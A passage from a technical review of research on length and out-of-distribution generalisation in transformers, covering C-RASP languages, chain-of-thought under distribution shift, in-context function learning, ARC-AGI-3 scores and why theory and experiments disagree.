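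Languages that look almost the same can differ in whether they have a C-RASP program. For example, there is a program for the language of strings made from the blocks ab and bbaa, but not for the language of strings made from ab and aabb.

In the first language, the prefixes "b" and "bba" both have one more b than a, but the next letter must be b after "b" and a after "bba". A program can distinguish them by also counting the b's that raise the excess of b's to two and the a's that bring it back to zero. These two counts are equal after "b" and differ by one after "bba".

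The second language has a similar pair of prefixes, "a" and "aab". Here the difference between the corresponding counts increases as the string grows, because every "ab" block also brings the excess back to zero. The counts therefore can't show whether the string is at the start or the end of a block. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 letters generalised to longer strings in the first language but not in the second.

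For each of the 125 languages, Yang, Veseli and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 strings of up to 50 letters and tested it on strings of up to 500. The model had to give the automaton's state after each letter. Accuracy stayed almost perfect well beyond the training length for languages with C-RASP programs and fell quickly for the others, with few exceptions at the level of whole classes. Ten times as much training data did not change this pattern.

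The researchers chose the network size and learning rate that did best on the longest test strings, then tried up to 1,000 random starts per language to find five runs with perfect accuracy at the training lengths. This selection makes the successes look somewhat better than a typical training run would, but it also makes the failures more convincing, since they occurred even with the most favourable settings. Averages over five runs showed the same split between successes and failures. Other designs may behave differently, because these transformers had no positional encoding and a separator between letters kept them from reading the answer directly off the latest letter.

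Li and Cotterell (2025) had concluded, more pessimistically, that transformers generalise only on a smaller class of regular languages. Yang, Veseli and colleagues point out that this study included only three languages that have C-RASP programs but lie outside the smaller class. Li and Cotterell also trained models to classify whole strings as valid or invalid, which may be harder than predicting at every step.

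C-RASP is less reliable for tasks that require retrieval. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares the predictions of seven theories with the performance of small transformers and large language models. One task was k-hop induction, in which the model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, moves to the token after it, and does this k times before returning the token it has reached. C-RASP programs can only count, so the theory predicts that this task is hard. But attention can pick out a token by its content, and small transformers learned the task and generalised to longer strings. They also succeeded on majority, which is hard according to theories in which each attention head selects a single position.

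None of the seven theories explained all the results. Predictions that a task is hard were right much more often than predictions that it is easy. Altabaa and colleagues explain that many "easy" predictions rest on a hand-built set of weights that solves the task, and training may never find those weights. Other theories give only an upper limit on what transformers can compute, so "easy" means only that the theory does not rule the task out.

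A theory may also correctly predict a failure but explain it wrongly. According to several theories, transformers cannot express parity at every length. But in these experiments, transformers did not even fit the training data for parity, which suggests that the immediate obstacle was optimisation. The best positional encoding also varied from task to task, which current theories do not explain.

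Even when a C-RASP program exists, its size may matter. Zetzsche and colleagues tested the parity task with a limit on the number of a's, where the program's size grows in proportion to the limit. They trained models on strings of up to 50 letters, or up to 256 for the highest limit, and tested them on strings two to three times as long.

| Most a's allowed | Accuracy on the longest strings |
|---|---|
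| 8 | 93.1% |
| 16 | 84.2% |
| 32 | 82.5% |
| 64 | 85.6% |
| 128 | 74.2% |

Accuracy was nearly perfect when at most four a's were allowed. On the task of checking whether a string has more than a given number of a's, accuracy was at least 93.8% for every threshold up to 64.

The parity results are worse than they look. With a limit of 16, the trained model scored 84.2% on these test strings, while a rule that checked only the limit and ignored parity would score about 97%. The rule would accept all the valid strings, which are half of the test set, and correctly reject most of the invalid ones because they have more than 16 a's.

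The result for a limit of 64 is not a fair test of the conjecture. The training strings had at most 50 letters, so none could exceed the limit, and the data fit parity with no limit equally well.

### Chain-of-thought on unfamiliar problems

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) proposes that models reason step by step by producing text that resembles the reasoning in their training data. Success would depend on how far a question is from the training distribution. To test this, the paper introduces DataAlchemy, an artificial environment for training language models from scratch. The researchers control the training distribution completely and can change the task, length or format of the test questions.

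For example, suppose a model has learned to move each letter of a four-letter string one place along the alphabet. A change of task might require an unfamiliar combination of moves, a change of length might use five-letter strings, and a change of format might add a new symbol to the prompt. The paper concludes that chain-of-thought reasoning breaks down when test questions depart from the training distribution.

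This explanation has the same form as the earlier bounds that add a distance term to the training error. Such a bound limits the error at a given distance but does not imply that the error will be large. For instance, Huang, Wen and colleagues showed with their dial task that greater length does not always make chain-of-thought fail.

A model can make errors when only the format of a problem changes. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) reports that a small model may have learned every rule for adding digits and still fail when the same numbers appear in a different layout. Once it gets the upper digits right, it may still attach the wrong lower digits. A single accuracy figure would not distinguish these errors from a failure to learn addition.

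It is uncertain how far results from small models apply to large ones. A large model's training data include many tasks, lengths and formats, so a change that takes a small model outside its training distribution may leave a large one inside it. Altabaa and colleagues found that pretrained language models behaved differently from small transformers trained from scratch, and concluded that a theory of large models has to account for their data and training as well as their architecture. But small models are the only ones for which researchers can be sure that a test question is outside the training distribution. DataAlchemy is therefore good evidence that training on worked steps does not by itself produce a general procedure, but weak evidence about how often a commercial model fails on unusual questions.

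### In-context learning of unfamiliar functions

A model doing in-context learning infers a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. Müller and colleagues trained small transformers to predict a function's value at a new position from noisy points on that function, given in the prompt. In one experiment, half of the training functions were waves of the form 0.2 sin(3πx + c) and half were straight lines. Training included no sloping waves, but when a prompt contained points from a gently sloping wave, the model's predictions followed it. Müller and colleagues note that Yadlowsky and others (2023) had suggested that models could not generalise in this way.

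The training distribution explains this success. The ideal prediction averages all the training functions, weighted by their probability given the prompt. If half the weight is on 0.2 sin(3πx) and half is on the line y = x, the average is 0.1 sin(3πx) + 0.5x, which is a sloping wave. A prompt of points along a sloping wave is also technically within the support of the training distribution, though very unlikely, because Gaussian noise gives every set of points a positive probability density.

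Averaging does not always help. Müller and colleagues also trained a model on functions with a single step up or down and gave it points from a function that steps up and then down again. The average of two training functions would fit these points perfectly, but each function alone fits some of them badly. Both therefore get little weight, and the ideal prediction is much too flat.

More examples can even make the predictions worse. Suppose that half the coins in training land heads 30% of the time and half 60% of the time, but the test coin is fair. After ten tosses with five heads, the ideal learner predicts heads with a probability of 49.8%. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, it predicts 60%, because by then the second type of coin is almost 800 times as probable as the first, although neither type is right. Müller and colleagues found the same effect with waves and lines. Their predictions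 for a sloping wave were good at first but got worse as they added points.

Trained networks also depart from the ideal prediction when prompts are very unlikely under the training distribution. As Müller and colleagues made the data less probable, the network began to base its prediction on the nearest example in the prompt.

### New tasks and long inputs for large models

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of game-like environments in which a player gets no instructions and must work out the rules by acting. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports that the best score by a leading model was 0.50% at the benchmark's release in March 2026 (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026), and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Both scores come from environments that are not public.

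This is a large improvement on tasks meant to be new, but it does not show that the models extrapolate. An environment is out of support only relative to a training distribution, and the developers have not disclosed their training data. Keeping the test environments private makes it harder to train on the answers, but a developer can still train on many similar games, whose rules may together cover those in the test. The score could have risen because models became better at learning unfamiliar rules, because fewer rules were unfamiliar, or both.

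The score also depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the environment. The 62.7% figure comes from a standard harness that the foundation uses to compare models. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with another harness that uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context.

Publishing the training data would let researchers search it for copies and close variants of the test environments. But, as with text, finding no match would not prove that an environment is out of support.

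Long inputs allow a clearer test when the developer states the maximum training length. The modified SmolLM3 described earlier passed such a test at 64 times its training length. But the test only required finding one hidden item, which is easier than combining information from the whole text, so passing it does not show that the model can use such long texts in general.

Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025), in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, found that attention outputs in Meta's language model Llama-3.2-1B vary less from input to input as the inputs get longer, so later layers receive values with a different distribution than at shorter lengths. Adding layer normalisation after attention improved length generalisation on two retrieval tasks but did not completely remove this shift.

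### Does distance predict error?

If performance on unfamiliar data follows a regular pattern, it can be predicted without a guarantee. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) compared many image classifiers on ordinary test data and on data from a changed distribution. For a wide range of changes, the two accuracies were strongly correlated, so classifiers that did better on the ordinary data usually did better on the changed data. The correlation was weaker in some cases, including certain artificial distortions and a dataset of tissue images from different hospitals.

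The addition experiments are a clear exception for sequence models. All ten runs with different starting weights had perfect accuracy at the training lengths, so this accuracy could not predict which would do well at 100 digits.

The correlation can also fail between architectures. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers, both trained on the Pile. Mamba models predicted ordinary text slightly better than Pythia models of similar size. But the smallest Pythia model, with 410 million parameters, beat the largest Mamba model, with 2.8 billion, at finding a phone number in a list of at least 70 names.

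Distance from the training data does not reliably predict generalisation across tasks either. The two languages made from short blocks had the same training and test lengths, but transformers generalised on only one of them. Another experiment by Jelassi and colleagues changed only the order of the prompt. Models trained on strings of up to 30 letters had to find a given short run of letters in a longer string and write what came next. Mamba and the LSTM did poorly beyond the training length when the run came after the string, but generalised perfectly when it came before, because they could check for the run while processing the string and did not have to store all of it. A distance based on length or token counts would be the same in both cases.

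Within a single task, distance can be more informative. In the copying experiment, the accuracy of most transformers fell steadily as the strings grew, and Müller and colleagues saw predictions get worse as prompts became less probable. A developer could measure such a trend at moderate distances and use it as a warning, but that the trend continues at greater distances is again an assumption about untested inputs. The developer would also have to measure the trend separately for each model, since two training runs that differ only in their starting weights can produce models with very different error rates on the same inputs.

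### Why theory and experiments disagree

One reason is that most guarantees concern the worst case, while experiments usually report an average. The copying model with Hard-ALiBi was almost perfect on random strings of 1,000 letters, but only about 4% of such strings contain the same run of five letters twice. The model could therefore make an error on every string with such a repeat, which would rule out a worst-case guarantee of correct copying, and still score about 96%. English text often repeats runs of five letters, so the model might make many more errors when copying ordinary text letter by letter.

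Theorems also tend to assume a better learner than the one in the experiment. This strengthens negative results, because what the better learner cannot do, ordinary training should not be able to do either, but it weakens positive ones. For example, the guarantees based on C-RASP hold only in the limit as training strings grow longer. A model trained once on strings of up to 50 tokens may therefore fail at 150 tokens without contradicting the theorem, or succeed for reasons unrelated to it.

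Some test inputs are also closer to the training data than their length suggests. In the addition experiment of Zhou, Alon and colleagues, the longest training sums had 40 digits, but the index hints came from an ordered list of 102 symbols. Each training example used a random stretch of the list, so all the symbols appeared in training. The best runs also used randomised positions, which number the tokens of short training strings from a range longer than any test string. With the digits in reverse order, each step of the sum depends only on two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are just 200 cases to learn. Almost every part of a 100-digit sum had therefore appeared in training.

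This makes the experiment similar to the setting of the theorems about structure, in which a model generalises because training covers all the parts and the rule for combining them stays the same. Those theorems do not apply directly, since the network was an ordinary transformer with softmax attention and its training did not force it to use the same rule at every position. The variation between random seeds fits this explanation, because the format made the right rule easy to learn but the network did not always learn it.
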